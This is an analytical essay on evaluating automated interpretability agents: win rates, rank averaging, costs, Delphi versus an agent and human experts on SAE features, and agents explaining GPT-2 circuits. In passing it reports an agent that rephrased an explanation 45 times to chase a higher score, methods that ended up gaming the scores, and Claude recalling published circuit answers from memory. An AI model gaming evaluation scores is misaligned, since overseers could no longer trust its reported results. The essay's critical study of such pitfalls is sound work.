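The published win rates don't show how high the correlation is. The French revisions are worded similarly, which suggests a high correlation, but revisions 2 and 3 scored very differently on the prompts written for them, which suggests a lower one. Chance predicts equal shares without any further assumptions, whereas a real gain would have to offset the effect of the correlation almost exactly to leave Gemini's one-shot explanation with a fifth of the wins in both layers. This makes chance somewhat more plausible than a real gain for Gemini, but the win rates can't show which is right.

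### Average ranks depend on the other competitors

Another problem with averaging ranks is that the comparison between two algorithms can change when other algorithms are added, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*. In one of their examples, a researcher enters a new algorithm and several weaker versions of it against one existing rival. The weaker versions push the rival down several places when the new algorithm wins, but the new algorithm drops only one place when the rival wins.

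InterpAgent's revisions can have the same effect. Suppose that the four revisions finish in the same order on all seven metrics. The one-shot explanation beats all of them on five metrics and loses to all of them on two. Its average rank is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 2 \times 5}{7} \approx 2.14.$$

The best revision is second five times and first twice, so its average rank is

$$\frac{5 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{7} \approx 1.71.$$

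The revision wins, although the one-shot explanation did better on five of the seven metrics.

The published scores for a feature in layer 4 show how much the pool can matter. FeatureFinder's explanation, "coding snippets and equations", ranked first with an average of 2.29. The one-shot explanation, "terms related to medical research and methodologies", came second with 2.57. Compared only with each other, the two tie, because each is better on two metrics and they are equal on the other three. The difference came from the four revisions in the pool. Dropping either the p-value or Cohen's d, so that separation counts only once, puts the one-shot explanation first.

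### A direct comparison

A fairer test would compare only the agent's final explanation with the one-shot explanation, scoring both on the same new prompts, because choosing an explanation by its score on the old prompts inflates that score. If the two were equally good, each would be expected to win half the time, however similar the agent's revisions are. With 300 features, a win rate of about 56% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For comparisons like this, Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference. Neither test depends on which other explanations are in the pool.

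The size of the improvement also matters, but a win rate doesn't measure it. A revision that is slightly better on every feature would win as often as one that is much better.

Liu and colleagues report that refinement raised their agent DAFI's average input score from 83.3% to 93.3% on 250 features. The score has two parts, activation on matching texts and no activation on near misses. For each feature, they tracked the weaker part, which improved for 35.2% of features, stayed the same for 64.4% and fell for 0.4%. So the average gain came from about a third of the features. Losses were rare partly because DAFI keeps whichever round did best on its own scores. Its gain also needs checking on fresh prompts.

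### Thirteen calls instead of one

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured costs on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini for both methods. The figures are averages per feature.

| | Model calls | Tokens | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 727 | 7.4 | $0.0002 |
| InterpAgent, four rounds | 13 | 16,867 | 176.3 | $0.0061 |

InterpAgent costs about 34 times as much as the one-shot method, but still only about $6 per thousand features. Explaining all 16,384 features of a small SAE would cost about $100. It would take 33 days to explain them one at a time, though the agent could work on many in parallel. SAGE, another agent, uses about 47 times as many tokens per feature as InterpAgent.

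The true amount of computation is probably higher. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe each round as writing test prompts, criticising the explanation and revising it. Three calls in each of four rounds, plus one for the first explanation, make 13. That total leaves out the seven metrics, four of which also need a language model. Even one call for each of those four metrics on each of the five explanations would add 20 calls. The agent's published instructions also give an expected time of 10 to 15 minutes per feature, not three, although that may include loading the model.

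The InterpAgent paper's cost projections for other models also look too low. It estimates $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, but the same method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured cost. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is low by the same factor, the actual cost would be about $0.41 per feature. That is affordable for a few features, but explaining all the features in an SAE with 16,384 would cost about $6,700.

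InterpAgent's 16,867 tokens would be enough to generate 23 one-shot explanations, not counting the computation needed to score them. The experiment compared InterpAgent with only one one-shot explanation, so we don't know whether four rounds of revision beat picking the best of even ten.

### Where the loop struggles

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the loop isn't guaranteed to converge on a better explanation. For the layer 4 feature, for example, the first revision replaced medical research with pharmacology and geometry, and later ones added Spanish word forms and agreement between nouns and adjectives. The revisions became more detailed but not more accurate, and all four ranked below the one-shot explanation. The agent flagged the feature as polysemantic, which may be right.

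Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also say that the language model writes weaker test prompts for abstract and context-dependent features. The agent's experiments may therefore be least informative for these features, which one-shot explanations are also most likely to get wrong. A better language model might help, but the win rates are weak evidence of this. Claude's and Gemini's are indistinguishable, and GPT-4o mini's is lower, but each model was compared with its own one-shot explanations.

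A test on neurons shows the same difficulty in an easier setting. The team used a small model trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which tends to give each neuron a single clear meaning. The agent wrote explanations for 14 neurons and tested them on new prompts. On average, an explanation correctly predicted whether its neuron would activate on 75% of the prompts. Accuracy was 100% for the neuron for "try/except" blocks, which have an obvious marker in the code, 94% for import statements, and only 69% for class definitions. The team found that return statements and numeric operations, which depend more on context, were also hard to test. They give no one-shot score for these neurons, so we can't tell how much the loop improved the explanations.

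## An agent, a one-shot pipeline and human experts on the same 27 features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared InterpAgent only with its own first drafts. Parkhamchuk and Payne scored an agent, the one-shot pipeline Delphi and human experts on the same 27 SAE features. They did this work in the fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the explanations for both automated methods and did the scoring. The agent scored slightly below Delphi and the experts scored far below both, which casts doubt on the scores as well as on the agent.

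### Where Delphi's explanations fail

Before comparing the methods, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. To pass, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, take only one or two sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 failed.

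| Failure | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | For feature 20, Delphi gave long lists of tokens and missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. |
| Effect on the output missing | 7 | For feature 11, Delphi described the input texts, but the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Delphi explained feature 36 as "short substrings", but it responds to tokens ending in "u". |
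| Hard to read | 3 | For feature 44, Delphi used 89 words to list days and time ranges. The pattern is times in formal event announcements. |

The 38% failure rate is based on 50 features, so its 95% interval is roughly 26% to 52%. The judges were also building a rival to Delphi, and two of their criteria cover tasks outside Delphi's scope, such as examining a feature's effect on the output.

Only nine of the 19 failures are mistakes about which texts activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing measure just that kind of mistake, so an agent could fix the other ten without raising either score.

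Parkhamchuk and Payne call the first type of failure a lack of sensitivity. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature activates on texts like its examples, a property of the feature that no explanation can change. For instance, a mathematics feature may fail to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in only about 6% of their highly interpretable features, but Parkhamchuk and Payne cite them as finding it in most interpretable features.

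This kind of gap is more common in larger SAEs. Tian and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Parkhamchuk and Payne's SAE has only about 16,000 features, so they should have fewer gaps, although Tian and colleagues studied a different layer and left out rare features. So better explanations could probably have fixed most of the seven sensitivity failures.

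### A tool for each failure

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave the agent tools aimed at each type of failure.

- For explanations that are too broad or too narrow, the agent could look at texts from all activation levels and at contrasting texts that don't activate the feature. It could also test a hypothesis on new texts. For a feature about recorded evidence, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough.
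- For missing output effects, it could list the next words that the feature makes more likely. It could also steer the model, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature while Gemma writes and seeing how the text changes.
- For factual errors, it could score a draft and revise it.
- For unreadable explanations, it had a notebook. It could save findings during the investigation and recall them before writing the final version.

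The hypothesis tests were the most useful. The agent could write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ only in the suspected element, and texts meant to disprove its current explanation. The matched pairs are the closest to a controlled experiment, because if only one text in a pair activates the feature, the element that differs is probably responsible.

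Steering needed more care. The tool chose the steering strength by measuring how far steering shifted the model's next-word predictions from normal. The best setting was usually around 2 to 3, and stronger settings produced gibberish.

Parkhamchuk and Payne considered letting the agent write its own code in a notebook environment with full access to the SAE. They chose fixed tools because these cost less and leave a transcript that people can read.

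In targeted runs on features that Delphi had got wrong, the agent sometimes did better. It found the paragraph breaks in feature 20. For feature 6, it correctly identified nouns related to television, while Delphi's explanation was about the preposition "on". The agent's explanations were usually shorter and easier to read. When it was wrong, it tended to be too specific, while Delphi tended to be vague.

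### The scores

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score, which InterpAgent also uses, takes little compute but is crude. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, less than half that of fuzzing.

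The agent's deficit of 2.2 points could easily be chance. The agent's and Delphi's scores have a correlation of $r = 0.81$ across features. If each method's scores also have a standard deviation of $s = 14$ points, which is about the spread in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores, the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)} = 14\sqrt{0.38} \approx 8.6 \text{ points}.$$

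With 27 features, the 95% interval runs from 5.6 points below Delphi to 1.2 points above, so the study is good evidence against a large gain on these scores but can't rule out a small one.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the correlation suggests that the two methods converge on similar styles of explanation. They may be right, but some features are easier to explain than others, and this alone would make the scores of any two competent methods correlate.

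They also grouped the features by concentration, the share of a feature's activations that comes from its most common token. "Best" appears to be the average of each feature's highest score.

| Concentration | Features | Best | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
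| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best score falls by 15 points from the most concentrated features to the most diffuse. The agent beat Delphi only on the most concentrated group, where Delphi already did well, even though experiments should help most with diffuse features, whose top tokens reveal little. These averages don't show the gap between methods growing as features become more diffuse, although Parkhamchuk and Payne write that it does. The experts trail Delphi by 19.5 points in the most concentrated group and 16.7 in the most diffuse. Most groups have only five features, so none of these differences is reliable.

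### How long runs went wrong

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so explaining all 16,384 features of the SAE would cost between $6,400 and $28,000. At the price Choi and colleagues reported, the amount spent on one feature would buy best-of-25 descriptions of 8 to 37 neurons.

The agent wasted much of this money. On feature 7, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments, then rephrased its explanation 45 times trying to get a 2% higher score, without running another experiment.

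Luck alone can produce a gain of that size. If 45 equally good phrasings, averaging about 80%, were each rated on a different set of 200 texts, the best would score about 6 points above the average. Rating them all on the same texts would shrink that gap, but even a third of it would be 2 points.

In long runs, which used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, the agent also lost track of early findings as later ones accumulated. Saving findings in the notebook helped, and recalling them before the final draft consistently improved the explanation. But in multiple runs, the agent reached a correct explanation and then made it worse with further revisions. In others, it kept refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again.

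The agent rarely used the steering tool, even though the effects that steering reveals are what Delphi misses most consistently. Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the tool's rare use to the scoring method, because knowing what a feature does to the output doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations also became more like Delphi's, which received higher scores.

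A simple script then beat both methods by trying several explanation strategies on each feature and keeping the highest-scoring result, a form of best-of-n selection. This is close to the control that the SAGE study lacks, because it tests whether several attempts can do as well as an investigation. Parkhamchuk and Payne's post gives neither the script's score nor its token use. If they scored the winning explanations on the same texts that the script used to choose them, its lead is partly inflated.

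They conclude that everything they tried ended up gaming the scores instead of producing better explanations. If so, giving the agent more computation could make its explanations worse, because it would have more chances to raise its scores by sacrificing accuracy.

### Why a fuller explanation scored 59%

Delphi explained feature 1 as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%.

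The explanation itself is unlikely to have caused this. Any text that contains "so far" fits both versions, so a scorer that applied them literally would identify at least as many activating texts with the fuller one. It might produce a few more false positives, but random texts rarely contain "thus far" or "to date". If half the test texts activate the feature and there are no false positives, a score of 59% means the scorer identified only 18% of the activating texts. The experts' version also specifies which word in each phrase activates the feature, and this detail may have made the scorer less accurate.

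The experts' explanation for feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every detection answer would raise that score to 69.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the explanation accurate when they tested it by hand, so the scorer may have misread it, although a wrong explanation could also score below chance.

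Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts lost points by being thorough. Over 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples, and these weaker activations tend to be noisier. An explanation that covers them needs qualifications, which a language model has trouble turning into yes-or-no answers.

Other studies support the idea that the problem was the style of explanation, not the people. People scored close to the automated methods in tests by Paulo and colleagues and in those by Choi and colleagues, where the expert could see the scorer's ratings. The SPAR experts wrote to meet the five criteria from the audit. Their embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the explanation, is only 1.6 points below Delphi's, so they seem to have identified the right subject matter.

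Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' explanations better by their own criteria, but did not test whether a reader could use them to predict activations. Their judgment therefore doesn't show that the explanations are better. The human test that He and colleagues ran for SAEExplainer would check whether readers can make these predictions, and it would take little work on 27 features.

### Features that make sense from the output side

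The experts explained feature 11 as anticipating a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are like this, and say that all automated methods explain them wrongly.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of why it matters both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both facts are needed to work out that the feature probably promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

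Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two cheap ways to describe the output side. The first multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries of $w$ are the tokens the feature promotes most, and the lowest are those it suppresses. An explainer then writes a description from both lists. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

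They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones written from activating texts. The input test checked whether sentences written to fit a description activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. In the output test, a language model had to pick out the texts that the model being studied wrote with the feature amplified. Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For Gemma-2 features, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

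They also manually compared ordinary descriptions of 100 Gemma features with those from the first method. The two were similar for 41% of features and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 23%, the output description was a more general version of the other.

An input description of an output feature is often incomplete but not necessarily wrong. The expert's explanation of feature 11 probably lost points because it described only the output side. Describing both input and output might have kept much of Delphi's 85.5%.

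The first method needs one matrix multiplication per feature and no experiments. Seven of Delphi's 19 failures involved missing output effects. A list of promoted tokens might have fixed many of these with very little computation, so they are poor evidence that features need long investigations.

The wording of a description can also change its score. To combine the evidence, Gur-Arieh and colleagues either gave all of it to the explainer or joined finished descriptions end to end. Giving the explainer all the evidence generally did better on the input test, while joining descriptions generally did better on the output test. They suspect that longer, more detailed descriptions help a model write activating sentences but are harder to match to a set of texts. The experts' detailed explanations might therefore have scored better on a generative test than on detection.

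### High scores from random models

An explanation can also score well when there is little to discover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They ran Delphi's methods on 100 features from each SAE.

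Fuzzing and detection scores were similar for the trained and random models in many settings. The smallest random models scored noticeably lower than their trained counterparts, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests that random models do so well because a random network still represents the same word by a consistent vector at its input, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on that word. "Activates on the word 'river'" would then be a correct explanation and deserve its high score. The score measures whether the description predicts the activations, not whether the model learned anything interesting.

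Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that comes from token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a feature that activates on a single token. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as features came to depend less on particular words. In random models, it tended to stay low.

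Parkhamchuk and Payne's concentration measure is roughly the largest $p_t$, so their best-scoring features are the kind that random models also have. Experiments can add little to the explanation of a feature that responds to one word. An average over all features therefore gives a lot of weight to cases where extra computation is unlikely to matter. Reporting results separately for high-entropy features would test an agent better.

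Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random model contains. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem using a trained model. It reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for SAEs whose feature directions were kept close to their random starting values, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

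The "close to random" directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows a learned component of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ of their length. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the activation patterns completely, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Their result shows that the score is insensitive to large restrictions on the SAE, but it doesn't show that fully random features score as well as learned ones.

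Some scores do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how well an explanation predicts how amplifying a feature changes the model's text, and trained SAEs scored higher on it than randomly initialised ones. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that its own scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE, while one existing measure rose.

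### Three readings of the tie

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider two reasons why the agent didn't beat Delphi. The agent may be too weak, or all methods may already be near a ceiling on the scores. They suspect the features cause the ceiling, because many have no clean description. Their examples also support a third possibility, that the scorer fails to apply careful explanations.

A ceiling set by the features explains why the best scores fall as features become more diffuse, but not why the experts scored 16 points below Delphi. If the features were the limit, careful experts should have ended up near the same ceiling as the automated methods. The script's higher score also shows that Delphi had not reached the limit. Parkhamchuk and Payne call the experts' low scores weak evidence for a ceiling, but those scores fit an explanation based on the scorer much better.

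The transcripts are the best evidence that the agent was weak. A stronger model might not have used 45 attempts on rephrasing or lost track of its findings. But Haiku also wrote Delphi's explanations, so a fair retest would use a stronger model for both methods.

The three readings predict different results in experiments that nobody has run on these features:

| Change | If the agent is weak | If the features have no clean description | If the scorer misapplies careful explanations |
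|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model writes for both methods | The agent pulls ahead | Little changes | The agent gains little from more careful explanations |
| People score the same explanations | The agent still doesn't lead | All methods do badly on diffuse features | The experts catch up or lead |
| All methods explain cleaner features | The agent still doesn't lead | All scores rise | The experts still trail |

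All three readings predict roughly the tie between the agent and Delphi that Parkhamchuk and Payne observed. Parkhamchuk and Payne used one SAE, one model to drive the agent and one scorer, so testing a thousand more features in the same way would make the average more precise but would not show which reading is right. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, makes the same general criticism of explanation-based scores, because such scores make it hard to tell a bad explanation from an uninterpretable feature.

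More than one reading may be true. The agent clearly wasted effort, and for feature 1 the scorer almost certainly failed. A stronger scorer may not fix this. Paulo and colleagues found that small scorers lower the scores, but Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar results on the same explanations. Those explanations came from Delphi's pipeline, though, so we don't know how either model would handle the qualifications in the experts' explanations.

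The easiest next step would be to rewrite the experts' 27 explanations as short, plain rules without changing their content, and score them again. If feature 1's score rose from 59% to about 97.5%, the original wording would explain the low score. The new test should also replace some random texts with near misses, like the close negatives that Ma and colleagues use.

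## Explaining circuit components: an agent against a one-shot baseline on six published circuits

Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts may have scored badly only because a language model had to apply their explanations. Well-studied circuits allow a test without that step, because researchers have already published what each attention head in them does and a judge can compare an agent's explanation with theirs directly. Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent did about as well as a one-shot baseline, and much of the paper explains why such scores are hard to trust.

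### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The best-known of these circuits supplies the missing last word of a sentence. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and three kinds of attention head do most of the work:

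1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to keep later heads from attending to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including "negative" name movers that lower the score of the correct name. Researchers refer to a head by its layer and number, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

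Wang and colleagues tested each role with experiments designed for it. To check whether name movers copy names, they took the model's internal activity at a name and multiplied it by the matrix that controls what the head writes. For name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring next tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### The agent and its baseline

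Haklay and colleagues' agent doesn't have to find the circuit. It receives the components and explains them one at a time, with Claude Opus 4.1 as its backbone. Besides activation patching, it has two main tools:

- Attention patterns show how strongly a head attends to each earlier token.
- The logit lens turns a component's output into scores for possible next tokens, much like the cheaper of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two output-side methods.

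The agent starts with a set of task prompts and some initial results from these two tools. In each round it proposes two to five hypotheses, writes new prompts that could distinguish between them, and chooses which experiments to run. Its instructions require patching, because attention patterns alone can't show that a head affects the answer. It finishes by describing the component in one to three sentences. A further prompt is then used to group components with similar functions.

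The six tasks come from earlier papers. The counts below are of distinct components in the published groupings that the team used.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | The sentence about Mary and John |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | The same kind of sentence |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", followed by a number above 32 |
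| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE", followed by "O" |
| Colored objects | A larger GPT-2 | 27 | 3 | The color of one object from a list |
| Entity tracking | Llama 7B | 61 | 4 | Which object is in Box F |

The first task leaves out eight backup name movers, which copy the name only when researchers disable the regular ones.

GPT-5 judges how well the results match the published ones. The three accuracy scores cover the descriptions of individual components, the assignment of components to groups, and the descriptions of the groups. The grouping score can be misleading because the groups differ greatly in size. In entity tracking, 40 of the 61 heads belong to one group, so a system that put every head in one group could place about two thirds of them correctly.

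The one-shot baseline also receives experimental results, but from a fixed set of experiments, and it explains the component in a single pass. The agent can also choose further experiments based on earlier results, which takes more computation. This is a much fairer comparison than SAGE's, where the one-shot method saw only example texts.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, or about 2,000 calls for all 140 components. It did about as well as the baseline, which had a smaller budget, so equalizing the budgets would not have helped the agent.

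### What the experiments on head 9.9 added

One published run shows how an agent can do sensible experiments without raising its score. The agent was explaining head 9.9, one of the three regular name movers. In the initial results, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the person who was not giving anything, and the logit lens often gave that person's name a probability above 0.9. Before running any experiments of its own, the agent hypothesized that the head identifies this person and promotes their name as the recipient. That is essentially the published answer, and a one-shot explainer could have given this hypothesis as its explanation.

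The agent then tested other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head responds to human names but not to companies, and that it favors the first-mentioned candidate when there are several. The published description contains neither claim, so the judge has no basis for giving extra credit for them. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing a key advantage of the agent, and point out that it earns no credit when only final explanations are compared.

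A more detailed explanation also makes more claims that could be wrong. The agent concluded that head 9.9 carries information about position rather than a name's identity, because patching did not transfer specific names. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' copying test. The patching result may be misleading, since the two other name movers still promote the original name when the agent patches only one head. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could test.

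So the tie has at least two possible causes. The extra experiments may not improve explanations, or they may improve them in ways that comparison with the published answers can't detect.

### Published answers can be wrong or partial

The published label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is "previous-token head", which should mean it attends to the token just before the current one. But Haklay and colleagues found that it attends most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

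The original role labels come from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which included a head in its analysis if it scored above 10% on a test for the role and disabling it hurt performance. A head can pass that test and still do something else most of the time. Roles in this model also change during training. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

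Entity tracking has a larger problem of the same kind. Its main group is 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 examples. They report that only 12 of the 40 attend most strongly to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and head 14.13 does so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens ranks a wrong object first in more than half of the examples.

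These heads may still be labelled correctly. One of the task's prompts lists seven boxes, so a head that picks the right object 30% of the time would still beat chance, and forty weak contributions can add up to a correct answer. But the description fits the group better than it fits many of its members. The published grouping also puts head 11.23 in three groups, so it's unclear what a correct assignment would be.

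Wang and colleagues reported gaps in their circuit, which failed the most demanding of their tests. Researchers who later use such a circuit as an answer key can easily forget these shortcomings.

### Claude had read the answers

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, without letting it search the web or run experiments. Claude listed the roles with their layer and head numbers. Compared with the published table, the list has all 16 heads in five of the six groups, each in the right place, plus two wrong entries among the duplicate-token heads. Claude seems to have remembered the head numbers better than the task, because its notes wrongly said that the repeated name is the right answer.

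GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It identified two of the three name movers correctly but described two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads. The judge's recall can matter too, because a judge that can recall a head's role might read that role into a vague description.

The agent's normal output did not reveal this. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, though one explanation from the one-shot system used the term "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though the model behind both knew them. A researcher looking only for perfect scores or copied phrases would have missed the problem.

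Guessing can produce similar results without memorisation. When asked about entity tracking, Claude said it did not know the circuit. It then reasoned that some heads would have to link objects to boxes, others to work out which box the question is about, and late heads to fetch the object. This is broadly what the published paper found. There are only a few sensible ways to do such a task, and researchers have described only a few tasks in this much detail, so a well-informed guess can get much of the circuit right.

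Memorisation and guessing also make the tie weaker evidence against agents. If a model can reach much of the answer without experiments, better experiments can improve its answer only a little. A cleaner test needs circuits that the model can't have read about, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes this approach.

### Adding noise to the evidence

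To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before either system saw them. For each result, they made a scrambled copy by randomly permuting its values, for example by reassigning the attention weights to different tokens. They then mixed the two:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{permuted}.$$

The systems receive the real results at $\alpha = 0$ and only scrambled ones at $\alpha = 1$. The team tested seven values of $\alpha$ on the GPT-2 indirect-object task, with three random seeds each. Accuracy changed little up to about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then dropped substantially for both the agent and the one-shot baseline.

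The drop means that Claude wasn't simply reciting the published circuit. If it had been, scrambling the evidence would have made no difference.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been relying on memory, or the real pattern may have survived the noise. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient and almost nothing on any other token. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the recipient gets 0.26 and a random token gets 0.61. If the permutation differs between prompts, the random token changes but the recipient's 0.26 does not, so a careful reader of several prompts could still work out what the head does. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the recipient gets only 0.09.

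The drop also doesn't show that Claude could have explained the heads without having read the paper. Scrambling the results gives the agent false evidence rather than withholding evidence, and the agent has instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that remembers the circuit might follow those instructions when the data contradict its memory, but still rely on memory to interpret data that agree with it.

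Changing the head numbers would better show whether Claude's explanations come from the evidence or from memory. The researchers could give Claude the real results for head 9.9 but label them as coming from a duplicate-token head, such as 0.1. Claude would still describe a name mover if it relied on the evidence, but would describe a duplicate-token head if it relied on memory.

### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

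Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that can be computed without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together.

A head's weights form two parts, which the method swaps separately. In Wang and colleagues' notation,

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

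The first matrix determines which tokens the head attends to, and the second determines what it writes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take two heads, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and exchange their QK parts. Run the model and compare its next-token probabilities $Q$ with the original ones, $P$. The measure of change is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

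where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

2. Restore the weights and do the same with the OV parts.
3. Average the two changes, using 40 examples of the task:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

4. Compute a silhouette score for the grouping. For head $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Then

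$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The grouping's score is the average of $s(i)$ over all heads. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and negative when heads are closer to another group than to their own. By convention, a head alone in its group has $s(i) = 0$.

Here is an invented example with three heads. A and B are both name movers, and C is an S-inhibition head.

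| Pair | Change from swapping QK | Change from swapping OV | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

With A and B in one group and C alone, $s(A) = (0.50 - 0.15)/0.50 = 0.70$ and $s(B) = (0.60 - 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75$. The other two possible pairs do much worse:

| Grouping | $s(A)$ | $s(B)$ | $s(C)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
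| A and B together | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A and C together | −0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| B and C together | 0 | −0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |

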